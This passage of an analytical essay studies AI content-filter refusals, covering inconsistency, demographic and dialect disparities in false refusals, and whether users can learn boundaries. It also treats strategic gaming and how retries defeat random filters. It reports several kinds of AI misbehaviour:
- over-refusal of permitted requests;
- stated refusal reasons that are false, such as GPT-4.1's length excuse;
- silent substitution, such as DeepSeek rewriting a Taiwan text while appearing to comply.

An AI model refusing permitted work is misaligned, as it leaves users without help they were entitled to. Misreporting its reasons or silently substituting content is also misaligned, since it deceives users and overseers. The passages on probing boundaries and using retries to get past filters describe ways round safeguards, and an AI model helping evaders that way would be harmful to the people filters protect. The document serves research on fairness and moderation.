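The conflicts were unevenly spread across groups. Versions of the first model disagreed on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of texts attacking women or men. For the second model, the rate of disagreement was more than twice as high for racist texts as for sexist ones. The researchers regard this as discrimination in itself. That view is open to objection, because texts about some groups may be harder to judge and so not be like cases, but people in those groups would still get less reliable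 protection.

### When arbitrary decisions shut people out

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. A lender that chooses borrowers by a poor method hurts its own profits, but applicants have no right to have it pursue those profits efficiently. An applicant may have a complaint if the lender discriminates by race or breaks a promise, but then the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise rather than the arbitrariness.

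Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes serious when one system, or many systems trained on similar data, makes the same mistake everywhere. An applicant then loses access to a whole field instead of one loan or job, and an arbitrary rule can't justify exclusion on that scale. They therefore suggest picking at random among several good models for each decision, so that the same person isn't wrongly rejected every time. For a content filter, this would increase the flip rate, so a provider may have to choose between giving everyone the same answer and spreading its mistakes across users.

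By this standard, it is reassuring that OpenAI and Stability AI blocked prompts about politicians almost independently of each other in 2024. If three providers each wrongly refuse 17% of harmless requests, all three refuse only about 0.5% of them (0.17³) when their mistakes are independent, but 17% when their mistakes are identical. Disagreement between providers annoys users who want to predict decisions, but a user wrongly refused by one provider can usually get help from another.

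This reassurance may not apply to other subjects. In the joke experiment, every model except Grok had large gaps for most of the reported pairs, always in the same direction, so a comedy writer would have gained little by switching among the other four. Many products also share one underlying model. But Creel and Hellman accept that the stakes matter, and a refused picture is usually less serious than a refused mortgage. The stakes are higher for someone who uses the service for work and loses their account after repeated false alarms.

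### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Evidence of worse treatment for some groups comes mainly from experiments that keep the request the same and change the information the system has about the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. In each conversation, an invented user gave a short introduction and then made a request that the model refused for some users but not others. The political requests were for arguments in favor of a left-wing or right-wing position.

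| Request | Refusals, conservative users | Refusals, liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing position | 44% | 76% |
| Left-wing position | 68% | 40% |
| Average of the two | 56% | 58% |

The model refused far more often when a request didn't match the user's politics. A liberal student who needed the conservative side of a debate would have found the model much less helpful than a conservative classmate with the same request would. This difference almost disappears in the averages, which are a recalculation. It is an example of Dwork and colleagues' warning that equal rates for two groups can coexist with obvious unfairness to individuals.

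GPT-3.5 also refused requests for prohibited information more often for women than for men, and more often for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups. It even refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers 5% to 10% more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the kind of request.

The political result is stronger than the others. Li and colleagues used five introductions per group, all written by GPT-3.5 itself. Refusals of prohibited information also differed significantly between sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent demographic effects may come from the particular introductions used. The researchers also chose requests near the boundary, where any change in context is most likely to matter.

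Later work suggests that such effects depend heavily on the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas that differed in race, gender, religion or disability, and asked them to do harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. On that task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. The differences between personas were much smaller, with refusal rates, averaged over models and tasks, ranging from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. The researchers conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated the effect of personas, which has shrunk as models have become more capable. Google's Gemma was an exception, with more false refusals in its second generation than in its first.

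The effect hasn't disappeared from commercial models. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,700 invented user biographies and asked them to rate statements from political surveys. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time for conservative users, 16.2% for liberal users and 11.9% for users described as politically neutral. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time, and no user characteristic changed its rate by as much as 5 percentage points.

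Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also showed no gap of that size in open refusals. But it often discussed the issue without giving a rating, and even after retries, ratings were missing for 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones. Counting only open refusals would have hidden this difference. A policy might sensibly bar a model from rating political statements, but it is hard to think of a rule that would make the answer depend on the user's politics.

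Some differences in how a model treats users are easier to defend than others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 627 personas and a questionnaire about stigma. The model refused at least once in three runs for 61.2% of personas who had not completed high school, compared with 4.2% of those with some college education. It also refused for 60% of personas aged 15 to 18, many of whom would be too young to have finished school. Caution towards minors, rather than bias against less educated people, could therefore explain part of the education gap, and a provider could justify that caution. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that an earlier Claude model withheld information more often from less educated users, which would be much harder to justify.

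### Language and dialect

A user's language can reveal as much about them as a biography. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and Swahili, at a temperature of 0. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Over 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person".

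It is debatable whether these refusals were mistakes. The researchers call them false because the prompts were neutral, but a sentence that begins by saying what a member of some group "tends to" do invites a stereotype, and GPT-5.2 produced one in over 40% of its completions in each language. English speakers got worse service if the refusals were mistakes, but Swahili speakers got weaker protection if they were justified. Machine translation may also have contributed to the difference between languages, because native speakers found that the software had mistranslated some group names.

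Models asked to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive words wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, according to *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026).

The evidence on dialect is mixed. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings to complete. Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. Qwen 3 VL 8B never refused. Almost all of Gemma's refusals (1,705 of 1,743) were evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, not open refusals. These replies may reflect confusion more than enforcement, but the user still had to ask again.

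Haq and Saldías also report that Gemma refused far less often when a user wrote in dialect than when a user stated an identity, but the dialect requests contained no biography. Without a biography, requests in Standard English drew 95 evasive replies and those in African American English drew 116, so for Black users the stated identity seems to have mattered more than the dialect. The study used one wording for each condition, and another wording might have given a different result.

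A change meant to make a model fairer can introduce a gap in refusals. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found this in one setting. When the researchers paired African American English and standard English texts, Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of 11% for each. After they retrained the model to reduce dialect bias, the rates fell to 5.5% for African American English and 2.9% for standard English.

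### Groups that requests mention or pictures show

A system may treat all its users alike but still respond differently depending on which group they ask about. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Such refusals make it harder for people to discuss their own history or religion.

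Uneven refusals of harmful requests have the opposite effect. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), among religious groups, models most often refused requests that attacked Jews or Muslims, and less often refused those that attacked Christians, atheists or Taoists. Jews and Muslims had more protection from abuse, but the result for Llama suggests that the same caution can block harmless requests about them. A single refusal rate for each group combines the two effects, so researchers need to test harmful and harmless requests separately.

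Some models that work with pictures also refuse more often for some groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on pictures of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for pictures of Asian people and 35.4% for pictures of Black people, while four other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a GPT model refused to alter pictures at different rates depending on whether the request involved a gay or a straight identity. It also sometimes changed its decision on the same request, so a user could not tell from one refusal whether it came from bias or chance.

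### Notice and reasons

Lawyers have long held that people should be able to know a rule before it is applied to them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, allows restrictions on free expression only if they are necessary and provided for by law. UN guidance adds that the law must define these restrictions clearly. Gomez and colleagues argue that a filter whose decisions depend on a random seed fails this test because nobody could have known the rule in advance.

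The test only partly fits a private service. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds states. An AI provider cannot imprison anyone, and its users can usually try a competitor. It also could not predict how its filter will handle every borderline request.

Some of the reasons for the legal ideal still apply. People plan around published rules, especially if they pay for a subscription or build a product on a model. A provider that announces one rule and then enforces another has misled them, even if the second rule is better. Stability AI, for example, could have warned developers before it began blocking prompts about election candidates in 2024.

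Explaining a refusal can help the user notice discrimination, change the request, or correct a mistake, for instance by showing a licence for a character. A generic error code doesn't help with any of these. Even where no statute requires reasons, a provider could reasonably say which rule it applied, announce rule changes, and warn that similar requests may get different results. It would owe more to users who depend on it and have no alternative.

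### The people in the pictures

Users aren't the only people with a claim to fair treatment. A person in a fake picture, or an artist whose character a system copies, may never have used the service. For them the disagreement between providers is a disadvantage. Suppose that five services each block requests for a certain fake picture 90% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

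1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The independence that gives a refused user somewhere else to go also gives a harasser somewhere else to go.

Opt-out rules add to the burden because they require people to find each service, learn how to object and check that the objection works. People may have to object again when a service releases a new product. Checking 20 services once a month, at ten minutes each, would take 40 hours a year. A film studio can pay staff or a specialist company to do this, but an independent illustrator has to take the time from their own work, and a private person may not know that the services exist.

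An opt-out also works only if the system can recognise the person or character. Providers can test their filters on famous faces, but they may have no reference pictures of a schoolteacher. Opt-outs favour celebrities, estates and large firms, even if the form is open to everyone.

An opt-in rule moves the work to the provider and the user, and protects people who have never heard of the service. But it also blocks satire, news illustration and harmless pictures of anyone who hasn't registered. A provider could block less of this material by using opt-in for the most harmful uses, such as realistic video of private people, and a looser rule for cartoons of politicians.

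### Is some error the price of scale?

Providers can reply that no system handles a billion requests without mistakes. Human moderators would be slower and would also disagree with one another. In the experiments by Gomez and colleagues, the filters disagreed most about texts that people also disagreed about. A provider could avoid uneven decisions altogether only by refusing everything or allowing everything, and either policy would treat many people worse.

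Scale is a good answer to someone who demands perfection, but it justifies only the total number of errors, not how they are divided among groups. Suppose that a system wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests. It might refuse 1% from every group, or 5.5% from a group that sends a tenth of the requests and 0.5% from everyone else. Both come to 1% overall, but in the second case one group faces eleven times the error rate of everyone else, which scale doesn't explain. A large provider is also better placed than anyone else to find such a gap, because it has enough data to compare refusal rates between languages and subjects.

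The reply also depends on people being able to get mistakes corrected. An error rate of one in a thousand is much easier to accept if the person affected can appeal and get an answer. The University of Chicago team found that few platforms explain how to appeal.

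## Can users work out the boundary from what is refused?

Providers rarely publish their exact boundaries, so users have to learn them mostly from how a system responds. Each response gives users a yes-or-no answer about whether a request is allowed, and some of these answers are wrong.

### How many tries would it take?

In the simplest case, requests lie on a scale from 0 (mild) to 100 (severe), and the system fulfils everything below some unknown point and refuses everything above it. A user starts with a request at 50. If the system refuses it, the boundary lies below 50, and the user tries 25 next. Every answer halves the remaining range, so seven requests locate the boundary to within 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 points.

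Suppose instead that each answer is wrong 20% of the time. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so the user sends every request several times and follows the majority. For an odd number of tries n, the chance that the majority is wrong is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong answers out of n. The result is 1.2% for 11 tries and 0.7% for 13. The user therefore needs 13 tries for 99% confidence in one step, and 91 tries for all seven steps. The chance that every step is right is then about 95% (0.993⁷).

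A user could save effort by moving to the next step as soon as one answer leads the other by four. This takes about 6.6 tries per step on average, or 46 in total, and is slightly more reliable. Even the best possible method would need about 24 tries, because singling out one of 100 positions takes 6.64 bits of information and an answer that is wrong 20% of the time provides at most 0.28 bits.

An efficient search can also get the user suspended. It always tests the middle of the remaining range, so the system should refuse about half of the requests. A user who made 91 requests would get about 45 refusals, and Runway, for example, automatically suspends users who repeatedly trigger its filters.

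### Why real boundaries are harder to find

The calculation assumes the same error rate everywhere, but answers are least reliable near the boundary, where most of the search takes place. If a system refuses a request 55% of the time, a user needs about 540 tries to be 99% sure that refusal is the more common outcome.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics and found almost none that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of a sharp boundary, because Gondil generally tried three wordings of each request, and three tries can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

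Repeating the same request many times can show that a model refuses a wider range of content than occasional tests suggest. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more requests to repeat Wikipedia articles about abortion. Dai and colleagues then sent it several articles 100 times each. It openly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused the unrelated "Skilled worker". In the regular rounds of testing, which sent each article only once, the model had never refused "Anti-abortion movements".

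Real requests differ in many ways at once, such as the people named, the style, the language and the earlier conversation. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and trying each one 13 times would take 13,312 requests. If the features worked independently, the user could change one at a time and would need far fewer requests. However, a filter may allow a politician's name and a weapon separately but block them together.

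The rules may change before a user finds the boundary. At five tries a day, 91 tries take about 18 days, and in 2024 some image services' decisions about politicians shifted from week to week.

Silent substitution can mislead users about what a model refuses. In the 12 attempts where GPT-4.1 did not openly refuse to repeat the article "Abortion", it still failed to repeat it. A user who counted only open refusals would have thought that 12% of the attempts succeeded, when none did. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A user who didn't compare the two texts could have thought that DeepSeek had complied.

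### What users come to believe

Ordinary users notice a few surprising decisions and look for an explanation, rather than searching for the boundary systematically. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, the informal beliefs people form from their own experience about how a system works.

The University of Chicago team that compared the policies of 14 AI tools also studied these beliefs in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024 for discussions of moderation in creative work and found 1,123 relevant posts about six tools. They then read a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers classified each one.

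Users had little official information to correct their theories. Only seven of the 14 tools' policies mentioned automated filters, and no image service that blocked certain words published a list of those words. The few appeal procedures in the policies mostly covered account restrictions rather than individual refusals. DreamStudio, an image service, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

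The table compares some of the users' theories with other evidence.

| Theory | What a user reported | How well it fits other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some words are banned | A request for a portrait failed, apparently because of the word "headshot" | Well for some services, which refuse names far more often than descriptions |
| The outcome is partly luck | Harmless requests sometimes produce random imagery that trips a filter | Well, since repeated requests often get different decisions |
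| The system remembers troublemakers | ChatGPT refused friends who kept trying to break it, but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts | Weakly, because the friends were probably sending different requests |
| Developers protect people they favour | ChatGPT refused Elon Musk and Joe Rogan but allowed other famous people | Uncertain, because opt-outs or chance could produce the same pattern |

Chance produces patterns that look like bias surprisingly often. Suppose that a system blocks 17% of requests about politicians at random, and a user asks for pictures of three Democrats and three Republicans. The chance that the system blocks no one from a given party is 0.83³, or 57%. The chance that it blocks at least one person from one party and no one from the other is

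2 × 0.57 × 0.43 = 49%

About half of all users who tried this would see only one party blocked, and some of them would reasonably suspect the developers.

Posts on providers' own forums show similar reasoning. In *Why Are Image Prompt Policies Still So Strict—and Inconsistent?*, a paying ChatGPT user whose tame requests had failed saw other users post pictures of celebrities, and asks whether accounts are on different tiers. Those users had probably posted their successes and not their failures.

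In *Critical Usability Failure*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Gemini for the shadow of a king losing his crown. Gemini refused, citing its rules on public figures. The user concluded that the filter treats every king as a particular modern politician, and the first person to reply agreed. One refusal isn't enough to establish this, and the theory also assumes that the stated reason was the real one.

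Gao and colleagues' sample cannot show how common these beliefs are or how often they are right. The researchers searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", which favours people with a complaint, although some users praised the filters for blocking sexual deepfakes. The study does show that people who meet the same refusals can draw incompatible conclusions. Some users stop experimenting. One gave up on ChatGPT's image generator after receiving so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas.

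### Does the wording of a refusal help?

Users probably learn more from a refusal that names the rule, but models seldom name it. Li and colleagues tested 16 models for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* and found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% referred to a policy or to the model's own rules. A user who is told that a request is harmful still doesn't know which detail led to the refusal or whether a milder version would be accepted. Most of the prompts were plainly harmful, so refusals of borderline requests may differ.

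Experiments on the wording of refusals have mainly measured how people feel about them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that people's reactions depended most on whether the response matched what they had expected. The 480 participants each read eight requests, imagined an innocent or a malicious motive, and rated prepared responses ranging from a bare refusal to full help. They liked full help best, whatever the motive. Refusals with an explanation did slightly better than most other refusals, particularly on transparency.

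Participants liked partial compliance best of the refusal styles, and it had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. The researchers defined it as a vague or incomplete response that appears cooperative and includes no statement of refusal. This is silent substitution, so users may learn the least about the boundary from the refusal style they like best.

Explanations for refusals also seem to satisfy people less when refusals are more frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. When the system refused two of the 18, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People were more satisfied with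 false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

The explanations in that experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not a content policy, so they may not work the same way for forbidden requests. They were also very short and repeated the same two reasons, and more specific explanations might work better.

Neither experiment measured understanding. A participant who rates a refusal as transparent may still be unable to predict the next one.

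### Can users trust the stated reason?

Whether a model can give the true reason for a refusal depends partly on which guardrail blocked the request. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) divides open refusals into error messages, canned replies that are identical across requests, and replies written by the model. It assumes that the first two come from separate moderation rules. If a separate filter blocked the request, the chat model may not have access to the reason, in which case any explanation it writes afterwards is a guess.

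One Reddit user asked ChatGPT why it had withheld one of four pencil sketches of foxes, and it replied that it didn't know. Another warned that, when asked, it will usually "make up something based on the prompt". Li and colleagues found that some older models, including GPT-4o, often write near-identical refusals themselves, so the form of a refusal is only a rough clue to its origin.

A model's reasons for refusing are better evidence if it writes them before it decides. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Holding the reasoning fixed made the final decision vary much less, so the reasoning does influence the decision. In some of the models, though, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine the outcome. Reasoning that accurately explains one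 refusal could therefore be a poor guide to the next, because the model might begin differently.

The reasons a model gives for refusing can also be inconsistent with its other decisions. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the Wikipedia article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", mainly because it was supposedly too long, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in which the model had repeated longer articles. A user who believed the stated reason would have shortened the text, perhaps with no effect.

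For a user trying to learn the boundary, the most useful test of a system's stated reason is whether it predicts what the system will do next. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and gives as its reason that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user, even though the answer about starfish is correct.

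By this test, explanations contain some real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make and explain decisions about medical, business and ethical cases. Other models then predicted the decisions on similar cases, with and without the explanations. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

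The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. If accuracy without explanations were 80%, a 30% reduction in errors would raise it to 86%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

GPT-5.2 gave one misleading explanation when it had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The study didn't test refusals, but a refusal could mislead in the same way if a model cited a general rule against mocking politicians and applied it to only one party.

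Users could also ask a model in advance whether it would refuse. Gondil did this and then sent the same request in a new conversation. The table shows how often the predictions were right. The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, which a model refused roughly one third or two thirds of the time.

| Model | All requests | Usually fulfilled | Usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
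| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Always guessing the more common decision would be right about 67% of the time near the boundary. The Claude models did modestly better than that, and the other two did not clearly beat it. GPT-5.2's confidence was little help either, since its predictions were right 89.8% of the time when it was most confident and 88.9% overall. All four models are old, and newer ones may predict their own decisions better. But a chat model can't be expected to predict the decisions of a separate filter it has no information about.

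A more reliable check is to remove the supposed cause and try again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for many kinds of unexpected behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 tries, but in only one of 30 after the researchers gave the function's two parameters neutral names. The same method would work for refusals. If Gemini refused because the king is a public figure, it should stop refusing when an anonymous shepherd loses his hat instead. Few users would send each version 30 times, though, and a provider might mistake the test for an attempt to get round the filter.

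### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether seeing a system's refusals helps people predict its later decisions. Zheng and colleagues showed each participant each type of refusal only once to prevent learning. Nahar and colleagues rotated the refusals among the questions, so participants had no boundary to learn. Gao and colleagues recorded users' theories but did not test them.

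The closest experiment used factual questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Seeing the model's explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. If explained refusals have the same effect, they will make users much more confident about where the boundary is but improve their knowledge of it little.

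To test whether users can work out the boundary from refusals, researchers could send several hundred harmless and borderline requests to one fixed version of a system, 20 times each, to measure how often it refuses each one. Participants would predict its decisions on 40 of these requests, study its responses to 30 others, and then predict its decisions on 40 new ones. One group would see bare refusals, a second would see refusals that name the rule, a third would see the model's own explanations, and a fourth would see silent substitutions. A control group would only read the written policy.

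A study of whether users can learn the boundary would have to use mostly requests that fall near it. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the models and filters refused only 1.2% to 3.9% of the Wikipedia articles, so a participant who predicted that every article would be accepted would have been right at least 96% of the time without learning anything about the boundary.

Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict refusals. If the system refuses a request with probability p, the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Suppose half of the requests always get the same decision and the other half get their usual decision 70% of the time. Someone who knew every probability would then predict correctly 85% of the time on average, so researchers should compare participants' accuracy with 85% rather than 100%.

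The experiment would need only about 76 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 70% accuracy, if participants' scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

Providers could look for learning in their own records by checking whether users are refused less often over time. A decline would be hard to interpret, though, because users may have understood the rule, abandoned the subject, or merely found wordings that pass. The experiment could distinguish these explanations by including paraphrase pairs, and pairs of requests that share striking words but ask for different things. Someone who had learned only which words to avoid would do badly on both.

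## Does a clearer boundary help honest users or those who want to get round it?

Whether a clearer boundary helps honest users or evaders depends on what the provider discloses. A precise description of forbidden results mostly helps honest users, but a list of the words or scores that trigger a filter helps evaders at least as much as honest users. A user who learns which words to avoid may be trying to get an innocent request through or to get something the policy forbids.

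### Gaming and honest clarification

Gaming a policy means changing how a request looks without changing what the user is seeking. Honest clarification adds true information that matters under the policy. If a café owner is refused a picture of a "shot" and explains that she means espresso, she has clarified a request that the policy allowed all along. Someone who wants a forbidden picture and rewords the request only to get it past the filter is gaming the policy.

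A filter may be unable to tell honest users from those who want to get round it, since both reword refused requests. Written policies don't help much. Gao and colleagues found that all 14 AI tools they studied forbid users to overcome the system's restrictions. But Runway's *How can I provide feedback* advises users who think the filter has made a mistake to report it, modify their inputs and try again. An honest user who follows this advice moves closer to account suspension each time the new wording fails.

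### A model of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats gaming as a mathematical problem. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic. In the model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants then change how they look under it if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort required. The decision-maker can anticipate this and choose a different rule.

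The same reasoning applies to a content filter. Suppose that its threshold is 0.70 and that the policy forbids everything that scores higher. A user gains b from approval and pays c per unit of score to make a request look milder. Closing a gap g is worthwhile if

c × g < b, or g < b/c

If b is $1 and c is $10, users will close any gap smaller than 0.10, so forbidden requests that start just below 0.80 will get through. The provider can stop this by lowering the threshold to 0.60. A user whose forbidden request starts at 0.71 would then have to close a gap of 0.11. That would cost $1.10, which is more than b, so the user would give up.

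A user with a permitted request at 0.65 now has to change it as well, which takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If the user can't do this, or doesn't think of it, the filter refuses the request. The stricter threshold gives the right result for everyone only if every honest user who needs to change a request does so.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same b and c. An evader who values the result at $3 will close a gap of almost 0.30. To stop that person, the provider would have to lower the threshold to 0.40, which would affect many more innocent requests.

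Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it classified reviews more accurately than a standard method even when spammers did only a little to game the system. The approach takes into account that some features are harder to change than others. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. By the same logic, an image service should rely more on what the picture shows than on the words of the prompt. A user can easily leave out a character's name, but can't remove the character from the picture and still have what they wanted.

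### What a stricter threshold costs honest users

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to pay to get it. Suppose that a tenth of the permitted requests in the example are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70. Adjusting one of these costs 50 cents on average, so the social burden is 5 cents per permitted request. It was zero at the original threshold of 0.70.

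They prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under their assumptions. Once people start gaming the system, any threshold that improves on the original's accuracy also increases the social burden. In the example, every threshold between 0.70 and 0.60 is a defensible compromise. A threshold below 0.60 is worse for both sides, because it requires more effort from honest users and also leads to refusals of some permitted requests that would take too much effort to adjust.

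The proof assumes that bigger improvements always take more effort or money. That is reasonable for loans, where creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to raise their scores. It is less certain for a text filter, since changing one word in a serious request might lower its score more than rewriting a mild request would.

Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the decision-maker becomes more accurate. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that when one group can adjust more easily than another, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the first group and wrongly rejects some of the second.

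Suppose that experienced users pay $5 per unit of score and beginners, who might be people writing in a second language, pay $20, while approval is still worth $1 to both. Experienced users will then pay to lower a request's score by up to 0.20, but beginners by only up to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.60, experienced users can get forbidden requests scoring as high as 0.80 approved, while beginners have permitted requests refused if they score between 0.65 and 0.70.

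Helping the disadvantaged group to adjust can backfire. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found cases in which a subsidy for that group left both groups worse off. Something similar could happen if a provider taught beginners how to phrase requests and then tightened its filter because more requests were getting through. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a more direct remedy, which is to account for these social burdens when training the classifier and accept some loss of accuracy.

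### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

If users game a published rule, a provider might prefer to hide it. Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. They accept, though, that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. In simulations for *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), simulated people observed the decisions of one fixed, hidden classifier. Within 100 observations, the classifier's accuracy fell to what it would have been if they had known the exact rule.

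Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a measure called the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a published rule

Keeping a rule secret can help or harm the provider. Secrecy makes it harder for evaders to know what to change, but honest people may also change the wrong thing or fail to make a small change that would have helped. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Secrecy can then multiply the decision-maker's maximum number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how much weight the older rules keep. If γ is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. This is a worst case, but it means that hiding a rule that changes often can harm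 the provider as well as its users.

A provider can also disclose part of a rule. The survey describes a method that releases information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass but unqualified people don't learn enough to game the system. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies how to jointly choose a rule and what to disclose about it. Both approaches depend on knowing how people will respond, which a provider with millions of users may not know.

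### Coded language on social media

Studies of social media show that people adapt to moderation even when they have to guess the rules. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders. Users adopted altered spellings, which grew more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used these spellings. The blocks may not have caused that difference, since the most committed users may also have been the most willing to switch.

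People with legitimate aims adapt too. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators tried to predict how TikTok's software would classify their videos, and used coded words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified. They complained that moderation was random, inaccurate and biased against marginalised groups. A provider that treated every coded word as proof of bad intent would punish some people whose content it had already wrongly restricted.

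People adapted despite vague rules in both cases, but neither study compared vague rules with precise ones. Adapting may also be easier for people who use AI systems than for social media users, because someone using an image generator only has to get the right picture and doesn't need words that an audience will recognise.

### Random decisions and repeated attempts

Choosing at random among several classifiers is useful protection against evasion when people apply only once, for example for a place at a school. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* found that people can't work out which classifier they will face, even if they know all the options. Randomness might therefore deter these applicants better than secrecy, which leaves a fixed rule to discover.

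AI users can usually try again within seconds, and they don't have to understand the rule to do so. If a system refuses a forbidden request with probability 0.9 on each independent try, the chance of getting it through at least once in n tries is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The table compares this with a fixed filter that always refuses the same 90% of forbidden requests and always allows the other 10%.

| Tries per request | Requests that get through, fixed filter | Requests that get through, random filter |
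|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 29 | 10% | 95% |

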